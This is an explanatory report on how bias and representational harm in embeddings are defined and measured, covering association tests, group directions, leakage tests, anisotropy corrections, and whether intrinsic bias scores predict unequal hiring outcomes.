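In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) survey definitions of representational harm and argue that most focus too narrowly on observable behaviour, such as demeaning language, discrimination or violence, with little attention to what happens in people's minds. They imagine a loan applicant whom an algorithm classes as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. She has lost no resources and nobody has treated her badly, but if the classification is wrong and makes her think less of herself, she has still been harmed.

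They would therefore extend the definition to changes in thought, feeling and emotion that could lead to harm. For example, a person might consider fewer occupations than before or grow more afraid of confirming a stereotype. Psychologists already have ways to measure some of these changes, using questionnaires such as the Social Phobia Inventory.

Chien and Danks also object that many definitions do not separate reflecting an inequality from causing one. They do not think every negative association is wrong. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may accurately describe the economy, and it could help a government design better policy. Removing the association might even lead a bank to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

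Chien and Danks's proposal fits what people usually mean by harm, but it is hard to apply because a company cannot survey its users after every search. They accept that companies will often have to infer changes in people's minds from their behaviour. In practice, much of the evidence would therefore be the same as before, but it would count only as evidence of harm, not as the harm itself.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, take up a related confusion. Researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the effects on people. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962, offers a way to separate them. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the theory distinguishes the words, the act performed in saying them (a request), and the effects, such as the salt arriving. Corvi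 and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts. The harm is their effect, which always includes entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. They define the three acts as follows:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people, and makes some characteristic a sign of genuine membership. Their example is a sentence that calls gay men unmasculine.
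- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by marking it as different, without making the characteristic a sign of membership. A sentence that calls bisexual people "messed up" does this.
- **Erasure** denies differences that matter socially, as when someone insists that bisexuality is not real.

Under this definition, a stereotype can be flattering or neutral, so a test that looks only for negative words would miss some stereotypes. Corvi and colleagues regard Chien and Danks's work as complementary to their own, because it classifies effects while theirs classifies acts. This seems a sensible way to settle that part of the dispute, but it leaves open how to show that an act had a particular effect.

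The three definitions apply only loosely to embeddings. A skewed association resembles a stereotype, and collapse resembles erasure because it merges a small group with a larger one. But the framework deals with individual pieces of generated language, and a system that uses embeddings may instead produce a ranked list of résumés with no sentences about women. Corvi and colleagues say the framework would need some adaptation to cover distributions.

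### Can a vector that nobody sees do harm?

These definitions differ on whether an embedding is harmful while it sits unused on a supplier's server. The argument that it is harmful focuses on groups. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms concern a group's standing in society rather than specific individuals, and so affect all its members, including those who never encounter the system. Rauh and colleagues accept that a stereotype can hurt people who never read it. For Corvi and colleagues, a system further entrenches a hierarchy as soon as it reproduces it, before anyone's beliefs have changed. An embedding that places African American names further from pleasant words reproduces a racial hierarchy in a form that any number of products can copy. One might compare it to a company's secret file ranking staff by race, which many people would say wrongs the staff even if no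 manager ever opens it.

The argument against calling an unused embedding harmful is that harm has to happen to somebody. Rauh and colleagues define harm as a real-world effect on people, and Shelby and colleagues define it as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment. An unused embedding has no such effects. It also doesn't address anyone, so it is hard to see how it could perform any of the acts that Corvi and colleagues describe. The comparison with the secret file is also weaker than it looks, because somebody at the company chose to rank those people, whereas a word vector is a by-product of training.

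The second case is stronger for word vectors that nobody uses, because a group's standing depends on what people believe and do, and vectors that influence neither cannot lower it. "Hazard", a term from safety engineering, describes such an embedding better. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a condition that could lead to harm, and counts stereotypes in learned embeddings as one. A supplier still has good reason to address a hazard, since it often cannot know how customers will use the vectors.

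People can use embeddings without seeing them. For example, a recruiter doesn't look at the vectors behind a résumé search, but the order of the candidates depends on them.

Harms are harder to classify when a vector is computed from a real person's record. If a company can infer a job applicant's gender from her stored vector, she may have a privacy complaint before anyone ranks her. Shelby and colleagues also count classifying people without their knowledge or consent as a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues instead treat it as a separate wrong that can lead to representational harms.

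### The classes applied to a résumé search

In the worked example at the start, the search kept a strong candidate out of the two interview places because she had a woman's name. If an employer used such a search for every vacancy, several classes of harm could arise at different points.

| Point | What happens | Harm | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier trains the model | Jobs and names take on a lean towards men or women | None yet, only a hazard | Nobody yet |
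| The employer embeds the résumés | Vectors record gender that applicants may not have stated | Possibly interpersonal (privacy) | All applicants |
| The search ranks candidates | Some strong women miss the shortlist | Allocative | Women who would otherwise have had an interview |
| Recruiters read many shortlists | Men fill most of the top places | Representational | Women in general |
| Applicants adapt | Women hide their first names or rewrite their résumés | Quality-of-service (extra work) | Women who apply |
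| Many employers use the same model | Gaps in jobs and pay grow | Social system | Society, and women most of all |

The skewed ranking lowers some women's scores without causing them allocative harm. A woman who drops from first place to second still gets her interview, and one who would have come fiftieth out of a hundred without the skew would not have got one this time anyway. Both still received a lower score because of their names, much as Chien and Danks's borrower received a bad classification even though she got her loan. For those who do miss out, Shelby and colleagues distinguish the lost opportunity from the lost income. They do not apply the distinction consistently, since they discuss résumé ranking as an opportunity loss but list hiring discrimination under economic loss.

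Allocative and representational harm can also occur separately here. If the software automatically rejects low scorers and no recruiter reads a list, women lose interviews without anyone seeing a page full of men. If a recruiter reads the list and interviews everybody on it, no one loses an interview, but the recruiter may still come to think of programmers as men. Someone would have to study recruiters to establish that psychological effect.

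Whether the search also gives women a worse service depends on the fault in the embedding. If the embedding penalizes every woman's name by the same amount, the search still ranks the women correctly relative to one another. If it represents women in too little detail, the search gets that order wrong, and the employer gets poor results too.

A rejected applicant can't tell from her own result whether bias played a part. Submitting the same résumé under a man's name, a counterfactual test, might show that she lost the interview because of her name. To find out whether women in general lose interviews this way, someone has to compare many applicants. The discouragement that Chien and Danks describe is also hard to assess from one person's case. A slight drop in one woman's willingness to apply may hardly matter, but they note that small drops across a whole group could change who applies and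 who gets hired.

### Which harms researchers measure

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They found the measures in 257 papers, through a search that ended in February 2024, and assigned each measure to one of Shelby and colleagues' five classes of harm.

| Class | Measures | Share |
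|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% |
| Social system | 205 | 25.9% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% |

Allocative harm is much better represented in Rismani and colleagues' review than in Blodgett and colleagues', where only four papers had a technique for it. The two counts are not comparable, however, because Rismani and colleagues covered all kinds of AI and, where a measure could fit several classes, followed the framing of the paper it came from. A measure that compares how often a model predicts a good outcome for two groups can therefore count as allocative because its inventors had loans in mind, even if no one checked who received a loan. Katzman and colleagues had the same difficulty with image tagging. They found four types of representational harm and five ways of measuring fairness, and any of the measures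 could be used for any of the harms, so a reader cannot tell from the measure which harm a researcher meant.

Most of the measures, including tests of association in embeddings, examine a component of a system, usually the model or its output. Rismani and colleagues class these tests under representational harm, as signs of a hazard. Only 26.9% of the measures had a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. An auditor who finds a skewed association may therefore have no agreed way to tell whether it is large enough to matter.

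None of the 104 measures for representational harm covered people's interactions with a system, which is where Chien and Danks would expect to find the harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case in the whole collection where anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced.

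## How is bias measured inside an embedding space?

Most tests for stereotypes in embeddings are intrinsic measures, meaning researchers compute them from the vectors alone, without looking at how a product uses those vectors. A developer can therefore run the tests before anyone has built a product. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology.

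### The association test, step by step

The test needs four lists of words. Two are target lists, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. The other two are attribute lists, A and B, such as male words ("he", "son") and female words ("she", "daughter"). Lists are more reliable than single words because many words have several meanings.

The first step gives every target word w a score, which is its average cosine similarity with the words in A minus its average cosine similarity with the words in B:

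s(w, A, B) = meanₐ cos(w, a) − mean_b cos(w, b)

A positive score means that the word is closer to the male words. The second step compares the two target lists and gives the effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

The third step, a permutation test, checks whether chance could explain the difference. The program pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way. For each split, it adds up the scores in each list and subtracts one total from the other. The p-value is the share of splits in which this difference is at least as large as the difference between the original lists. For long lists, researchers usually try a random sample of the splits.

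Suppose that "engineer" and "programmer" score 0.20 and 0.10, while "nurse" and "librarian" score −0.05 and −0.15. The two averages are 0.15 and −0.10, so they differ by 0.25. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.155, and d is 0.25 / 0.155, or about 1.6. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But there are only six ways to split four words into two pairs:

| First list | Second list | Difference between totals |
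|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10 (the real split) | −0.05, −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.20, −0.05 | 0.10, −0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.20, −0.15 | 0.10, −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.10, −0.05 | 0.20, −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.10, −0.15 | 0.20, −0.05 | −0.20 |
| −0.05, −0.15 | 0.20, 0.10 | −0.50 |

Only the real split, one of six, reaches 0.50, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. With two words in each list, p can't be lower than that however extreme the scores are, so these lists are too short to give a significant result. Three words per list allow 20 splits and a minimum p of 0.05, while four words allow 70 splits and a minimum of about 0.014. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee a significant result.

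Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used longer word lists. With the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects, they found an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below 0.0000001. With eight male and eight female names, tested against career and family words, they found an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001.

A negative effect size means that the association runs the other way. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a p-value above 0.95 then indicates a significant result in that direction. Another version of the test uses a single list of target words and divides each word's score by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used it to compare occupation words with women's share of jobs.

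### What the effect size leaves out

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that an embedding's effect size cannot be compared with one from a psychology experiment, since the embedding's describes variation among words and the experiment's describes variation among people. For careers and family, the embedding's effect size was 1.81 and people's was 0.72, but this gap does not mean that the embedding is more biased than people are.

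The effect size is also a poor measure of how strong an association is. If all four scores in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.6, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Adding 0.30 to every score would not change d either, although all four occupations would then be closer to men than to women.

In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved that d always lies between −2 and 2 if the formula uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words rather than by one less. They also proved that d can be zero when individual words are biased. For example, if each target list contains two words, one scoring 0.20 and the other −0.20, the averages are equal and d is zero, although each of the four words leans towards one sex or the other.

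A single word's score avoids this fault because it is zero only when the word is, on average, equally close to both groups. But its largest possible value depends on how far apart the male and female words are in the model, so a score of 0.10 can indicate strong bias in one model and weak bias in another. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the test is useful for confirming that a stereotype exists but not for measuring its severity. Ranking products by their effect sizes is therefore a misuse of the test.

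### Sentences, pictures and video

Many current models produce vectors for whole sentences. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the test by putting each word into a plain template, such as "This is Katie", and comparing the sentence vectors. Sentences also made it possible to test stereotypes that are hard to express in single words, such as a double bind that psychologists have found for women in jobs typically held by men. Women who clearly succeed seem less likable than equally successful men, and women whose success is unclear seem less competent. To test for this bias, the paper compared sentences describing a named woman or man as an engineer "with superior technical skills" to sentences calling the engineer likable or hostile.

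They tested seven sentence encoders. The oldest method, which averages GloVe vectors, associated European American names with pleasantness in both the word version (1.41) and the sentence version (0.52) of the test. BERT showed no significant association in either (−0.11 and 0.05). The word result is poor evidence that BERT is free of racial bias, because the word version also missed an obvious association in BERT, finding no significant difference between flowers and insects. The sentence version did find that difference, so its result for names deserves a little more weight.

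Other results were inconsistent. Two tests, with equally long lists, compared mathematics and science with the arts, and both subjects should have leaned towards men. In BERT's sentence vectors, one test gave a p-value of 0.00001 and the other 0.14. For GPT, an early model from OpenAI, the values were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that a result may not hold for words or sentences outside the lists.

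To measure bias in image embeddings, researchers replace the words with images. They run photographs, such as pictures of flowers and insects, through a trained network and compare the resulting vectors, as *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) describes. A network computes a vector at each of its layers, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) stresses that the best layer to use depends on the model and how it was trained. Photographs also differ in background, lighting and clothing, which can affect the score unless the researchers balance them across groups.

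*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) extended the test to models that combine pictures with text. Researchers can then check whether pairing the word "doctor" with a picture of a woman doctor weakens its association with men. Two of the picture collections had too little diversity in gender and race for a full set of balanced tests. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the models in these tests linked pleasant concepts more closely to lighter skin and European American names than to darker skin and African Americans.

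*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) applies the idea to videos made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. CLIP turns the videos into vectors, so bias in CLIP could affect the result. To check this, the researchers asked people to judge the videos. Where the test found a significant bias for an occupation or an award, the human judgments agreed on its direction. The method compares embeddings, but it measures bias in Sora's output, not in the vectors inside Sora.

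### Projection onto a group direction

Researchers can also look for a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to gender. The simplest is the vector g = he − she. The cosine between g and an occupation word then shows which way the word leans and how far. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations in this way. They also defined an overall measure, called Direct Bias, for a list W of words that ought to be neutral:

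Direct Bias = (1/|W|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here |W| is the number of words, and the constant c sets how strictly to count small leanings. Because the formula ignores the sign of each cosine, words that lean in opposite directions cannot cancel each other out, as they can in the effect size. However, the score does not show which group the words lean towards.

A word's score in the association test is also a projection onto a group direction, one defined by the averages of two lists of attribute words. Schröder and colleagues showed that the score equals cos(w, a − b) multiplied by the length of a − b, where a and b are the averages of each list's word vectors after scaling every vector to length 1.

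A direction based on one pair of words is unreliable, so researchers often combine many pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The usual technique is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, but this can be the wrong direction. Suppose two pairs differ by (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). The differences have the same sign on the first axis and opposite signs on the second, so the first axis should represent gender. Principal component analysis picks the second axis instead because the differences there are larger. Direct Bias then gives the maximum score of 1 to a word that is equally close to both groups, and 0 to a word that leans as far as possible towards one of them.

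Schröder and colleagues took 25 gendered pairs in BERT's embedding space and found that most of their directions had little in common. Two unusual pairs largely determined the combined direction, and without them it matched the other 23 better. The researchers recommend comparing each pair's direction with the combined direction before using the combined one. If the pairs agree only weakly, a subspace with several dimensions may work better than a single direction.

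Scoring words on a single axis from "he" to "she" has two further limits. A score of zero doesn't distinguish a word that is close to both groups from one that is close to neither. Words can also score beyond "he" and "she" themselves. If "she" scores −0.3, "pregnant" could score −0.5. It would make little sense to call "pregnant" more female than "she", so the scores are not percentages of femaleness. Reporting a word's similarity to each group separately avoids the first problem and makes the second easier to notice.

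### Leakage tests

Association tests and group directions look for a particular pattern that the researcher has specified. A leakage test instead checks whether a vector contains any usable information about a protected trait. Researchers start with documents, such as biographies, for which they know each person's gender. They remove names, pronouns and titles, embed what remains, and train a classifier to predict gender from some of the vectors. They then count how often it is right about people whose vectors it has not seen. A simple linear classifier estimates the probability that vector v belongs to a woman as

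1 / (1 + exp(−(u · v + k)))

where training sets the vector u and the number k. The vector u is itself a group direction, but the program chooses it because it predicts gender well and not because it matches a list of word pairs.

The classifier's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the people are women, a classifier that always predicts "woman" is right 70% of the time, so an accuracy of 72% would indicate very little leakage. Even high accuracy can come partly from legitimate information. An embedding of a nurse's résumé has to represent nursing, and nursing experience predicts that someone is a woman. Testing people within one occupation helps to separate this information from other traces of gender.

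Even complete leakage does not prove that anyone is worse off. In the worked example at the start, the two strong résumés had gender values of 0.28 and −0.28, so a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. But both résumés got the same score when the job advert had no gender lean. Leakage makes unequal treatment possible, but whether it happens depends on how the downstream system uses the vector.

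A leakage test that finds nothing does not prove that an embedding is safe either. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier fails, but a more flexible one could separate them. Information can also lie along several directions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes Iterative Nullspace Projection, which allows for this by training a linear classifier, removing the direction it used, and repeating the process with a new classifier.

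### The choice of words

All these measures except leakage tests depend on someone's choice of words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their lists from earlier psychological studies to limit their own influence, but even established lists produce different results. When they tested the names from the résumé experiment, the effect size was 1.50 with an older list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with a newer, shorter one. Both results were significant and supported the same conclusion.

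Changing the target words can mislead more seriously. Schröder and colleagues measured gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using two lists of job titles. The shorter list gave a lower effect size, even though it separated the scores of stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less biased by choosing different words, without changing its embeddings.

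Names cause particular difficulty in tests for race. *Anchoring race* compares ways of building a race direction in three embeddings, trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Directions based on sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable than the alternatives and matched human ratings best. Directions based on American names did not carry over as well to other text. An auditor in South Africa who reused a list of American names could therefore get a poor measurement.

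### Embedding spaces with an uneven spread

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, but in many models they are spread unevenly, a condition called anisotropy. A few directions then dominate the cosine and can hide differences in meaning along the others. This can change the effect size, because some word lists may be affected more than others. The effect size would stay the same if all the association scores shrank by the same proportion.

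Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested a correction called ZCA whitening on seven models. They took up to 100,000 vectors from each model and calculated the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the vectors spread. Each vector x then becomes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The formula centres the vectors and gives them the same spread in every direction, while moving them as little as possible. Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard association tests before and after whitening. They also used a standard set of word pairs to check how well cosine similarity matched people's judgments of which words are related.

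| Model | Average cosine of random vectors | Agreement with people, before → after | Tests that gained or lost significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 5 of 10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 1 of 10 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 5 of 10 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 3 of 10 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 4 of 10 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 1 of 10 |
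| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 3 of 10 |

Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 results. Twelve were significant only before whitening and ten only afterwards. Eight of the twelve concerned race. In GloVe, the effect size for European American and African American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 on the longest list of names, though both shorter lists still gave significant results. This GloVe model was smaller than the one in the 2016 draft, so the drop does not overturn the original finding. Whitening also revealed associations. In GPT-2, weapons at first appeared to be more closely associated with pleasantness than musical instruments were, with an effect size of −0.87, but whitening reversed the association and changed the effect size to 1.05.

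The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2, whose cosines were nearly useless without it. It is weaker for the two SimCSE models, which were trained contrastively, as many current embedding models are. Whitening did not significantly change how well they agreed with people on related words, and it made both slightly worse on a separate test of sentence similarity. When whitening changes the bias result for such a model, it is unclear whether the original or the whitened result is right.

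The choice of measure also depends on its purpose. If a résumé search ranks candidates by ordinary cosine similarity, any distortion in that cosine affects the applicants, so an auditor should measure the uncorrected cosine. Whitened scores are more useful for studying which associations a model has learned. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) describes another way to handle uneven spaces, which is to project vectors onto a subspace that isolates the meaning of interest.

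### Sampling error

Researchers often compare averages, such as the average vector of women's résumés and that of men's. With few documents these averages are imprecise, and the imprecision makes the groups look further apart than they are. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, explain why. Random errors move each entry of a vector up or down, but squaring the differences turns every error into extra distance. On average,

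measured squared distance = true squared distance + Σₖ Var(θ̂ₖ − φ̂ₖ)

where θ̂ₖ and φ̂ₖ are the estimated values of entry k in the two average vectors, and Var is the variance of the error in their difference. More data reduces this extra term. But if one group is much smaller than the other, the term is larger than for two equal groups, whatever the total sample.

If 1,000 documents are split into two groups that vary equally, the extra term is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This sum is 0.004 for two groups of 500 and 0.011, about 2.8 times as much, for groups of 900 and 100. A researcher could wrongly conclude that a small racial minority differs from the majority more than women differ from men. Green and colleagues demonstrated the problem by randomly assigning tweets containing the word "children" to groups, so the true distance was zero. Groups split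 90–10 still appeared further apart than groups split 50–50, and the relative gap was much the same with 10,000 tweets as with 200.

Their correction estimates the variance for each entry and subtracts it from the squared difference. In simulations, this recovered the true squared distance on average, even for unequal groups. For cosine similarity, a small error remains. Individual estimates also varied widely in Twitter data, so reliable comparisons may still need large samples. The variance also can't be estimated from a ready-made static embedding, because it has only one vector for each word.

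### Measures used on current models

Researchers still use the 2016 association test. It appears in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness checks, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the word and sentence versions among current measures. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, uses a simpler score for each model's text encoder. The score is an occupation's average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words.

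The most relevant recent example for hiring is *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* by Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), two employees of a recruitment company. They applied the test to the Gemma and Qwen3 embedding models, with 40 artificial job adverts as the targets. Half of the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In both models, the competitive adverts leaned more towards male words than the collaborative ones, whether they embedded only the job titles or the full descriptions. All the effects were significant, with sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

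This is good evidence that gender associations persist in recent embedding models, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. The type of job differed too, because the competitive adverts had titles such as "Regional Director" and the collaborative ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator". Kitahara and Yamaguchi also state that the collaborative adverts must lie closer to female words than to male ones. The effect size does not show this, because it could be the same if both kinds of advert leaned towards men and the competitive ones leaned further.

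Leakage tests and group directions require access to a model's vectors, which companies that sell chatbots do not always provide. Many studies of chatbots therefore examine the text the models write. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) takes this approach and also justifies it by citing critics who found that embedding measures do not correlate with bias in a model's decisions.

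## Does measured bias predict unequal outcomes?

The critics who found that embedding measures do not track a model's decisions compared intrinsic measures, such as the association test, with extrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures describe how a downstream system treats different groups of people, which is closer to what a job applicant cares about.

### Measuring outcomes

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that half of each group are qualified. A screening tool picks 50 men, of whom 40 are qualified, and 30 women, of whom 27 are qualified.

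| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of qualified applicants whom the tool picks) | 40/50 = 80% | 27/50 = 54% |
| Precision (share of those picked who are qualified) | 40/50 = 80% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants whom the tool picks) | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |

Many researchers measure the gap in error rates between groups. Here the tool misses 46% of the qualified women and 20% of the qualified men, a gap of 26 percentage points. A tool with no such gap satisfies a criterion called equality of opportunity. Precision, the share of selected candidates who are qualified, is higher for women, because the tool applies a stricter standard to them and selects few who are unqualified. An auditor who checked only precision could conclude that the tool favours women.

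The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, regardless of qualifications. Under guidelines from the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio is 30% / 50% = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

The guidelines make an exception for small numbers. If the tool had picked 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but picking 8 of the 20 at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. A ratio above 0.8 can also count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

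A counterfactual test changes only a group signal, such as a name, and records whether the output changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, set out several measures for applying this test to a tool that ranks résumés by cosine similarity. The score change is the average difference between the similarity scores of the altered and original résumés. The flip rate is the share of candidates who enter or leave the shortlist, and retention is the share of the original shortlist that stays on it.

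Flip rate and retention depend on which résumés the altered ones compete against. Yashwant and colleagues rank them only against other résumés with the same alteration. If a tool subtracted 0.05 from every woman's score, many women would fall below men in a real search. But the women would keep their order relative to each other, so the flip rate would be zero and only the score change would show the penalty.

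The score change is also hard to interpret, because its effect on rank depends on how close together the candidates' scores are. Yashwant and colleagues treat an average change of up to 0.02 as acceptable. If the scores of 100 candidates are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, a candidate who loses 0.02 drops about ten places, enough to push the best candidate off a shortlist of ten. If all the scores lie between 0.70 and 0.72, the same loss could move the best candidate from first place to last. For a ranking tool, comparing a group's share of the top places with its share of the qualified candidates is therefore more informative.

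### The first large test

By 2020 many researchers were using the association test to judge methods for removing bias, assuming that a lower score meant a fairer product. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it.

Some of the models worked out whom a pronoun refers to in English text, a task called coreference resolution. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other models detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. All the tests concerned gender, except for one in Spanish that concerned migrants.

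To see whether the two kinds of measure move together, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed embeddings with many different levels of bias. They produced them in two ways:

- **Changing the text before training.** To reduce bias, they dropped some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a housekeeper. To increase it, they dropped some that go against a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is an analyst. They removed less than 5% of the text.
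- **Moving the finished vectors.** An algorithm called Attract-Repel pushed "she" away from "housekeeper" and pulled it towards "analyst", or did the reverse.

For each embedding, one study computed the association score, trained a system on the vectors while keeping them fixed, and measured the gaps in precision and recall.

The link was clearest in coreference with word2vec, where both gaps had a moderate positive correlation with the association score. The correlation disappeared with fastText, a program that builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest this is because changing one word's vector also affects other words that share its fragments.

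For English hate speech detection, measured bias did not correlate overall with unequal outcomes. The correlation with recall was positive when researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the text. The Spanish gender tests showed no positive correlation, although there were fewer data points for Spanish.

Even with unaltered embeddings, the program used to create them affected whether the English system was more precise on hate speech aimed at men or at women. Its precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the association test to measure progress in removing bias and test applications directly instead.

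### Matching the two measures

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) doubted that this was a fair test. One of the association tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the coreference sentences were about jobs such as physician and secretary. Both involve gender stereotypes, but changing one need not affect the other.

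They therefore took the words for the association test from the data used to measure outcomes. For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in the sentences, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful or harmless tweets and of each group. They added a test for race comparing tweets that sounded African American with tweets that sounded white. They produced 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the values rather than their size.

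| Outcome | Correlation with standard word lists | Correlation with matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matched words, every coreference correlation was strong and significant for both word2vec and fastText. For hate speech, only one of the twelve matched correlations was significant, which could easily be chance given that many tests.

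Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, though they could not confirm it. A coreference system decides whether "she" refers to "physician" or "secretary", which is almost the same comparison as in the association test. A hate speech detector judges a whole tweet, and a tweet that contains a hateful word may not be hate speech. The strong result may therefore apply only to systems whose decisions depend on a few known words.

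Matching the scores alone would have a smaller effect than the table shows, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to alter the embeddings. For the standard column, they had mostly altered the embeddings of words about careers, science and the arts, so the coreference results were less likely to change.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) also argues that earlier studies of language models may have found no link because they used mismatched measures. Using the same measure for the pre-trained model and for tasks that users set by prompting, it finds that bias carries over from the model to the tasks.

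### What can break the link

The same biased embedding can lead to equal or unequal scores, depending on whether the classifier uses the part of the vector that differs between groups. A linear classifier scores a vector v as w · v + k, where w is its weights and k is a constant, so changing a man's name to a woman's changes the score by w · (v_woman − v_man). In the earlier worked example, the two strong résumés were at (0.96, 0.28) for the man and (0.96, −0.28) for the woman. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and k = 0 scores both at 0.96. If the weights are (1, 0.5) instead, the classifier also uses the gender axis, and the man's résumé scores 1.10 while the woman's scores 0.82.

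A classifier learns its weights from training data, and the labels in that data may be biased. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, but past recruiters marked 80 of the men and only 50 of the women as suitable. A system that reproduces these labels perfectly has a recall of 100% for both sexes, so an auditor who trusts the labels will find no gap in errors. Yet the system selects 80% of the men and 50% of the women, a ratio of about 0.63. It can do this without any stereotype about jobs in its embeddings, as long as it has some trace of each applicant's sex.

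Many developers also retrain the embeddings for the task, which can change the bias in either direction. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system for matching résumés to jobs. When its developers put gender information back into the training résumés, the gender gap in the rankings widened by about 10%. They mainly blame the data, in which 72% of the résumés came from men. When they also trained the system on harder examples of poor matches, the gap widened by only about 6%.

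Retraining does not reliably remove what a model has already learned, either. After training for job matching, the model in *Unified Work Embeddings* associated gender with occupation about as strongly as before on one test and more strongly on another. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews research on language models in which some studies report weak or negligible correlations after retraining, while others report stronger ones when users only prompt the model. The hate speech and coreference results are divided in a similar way.

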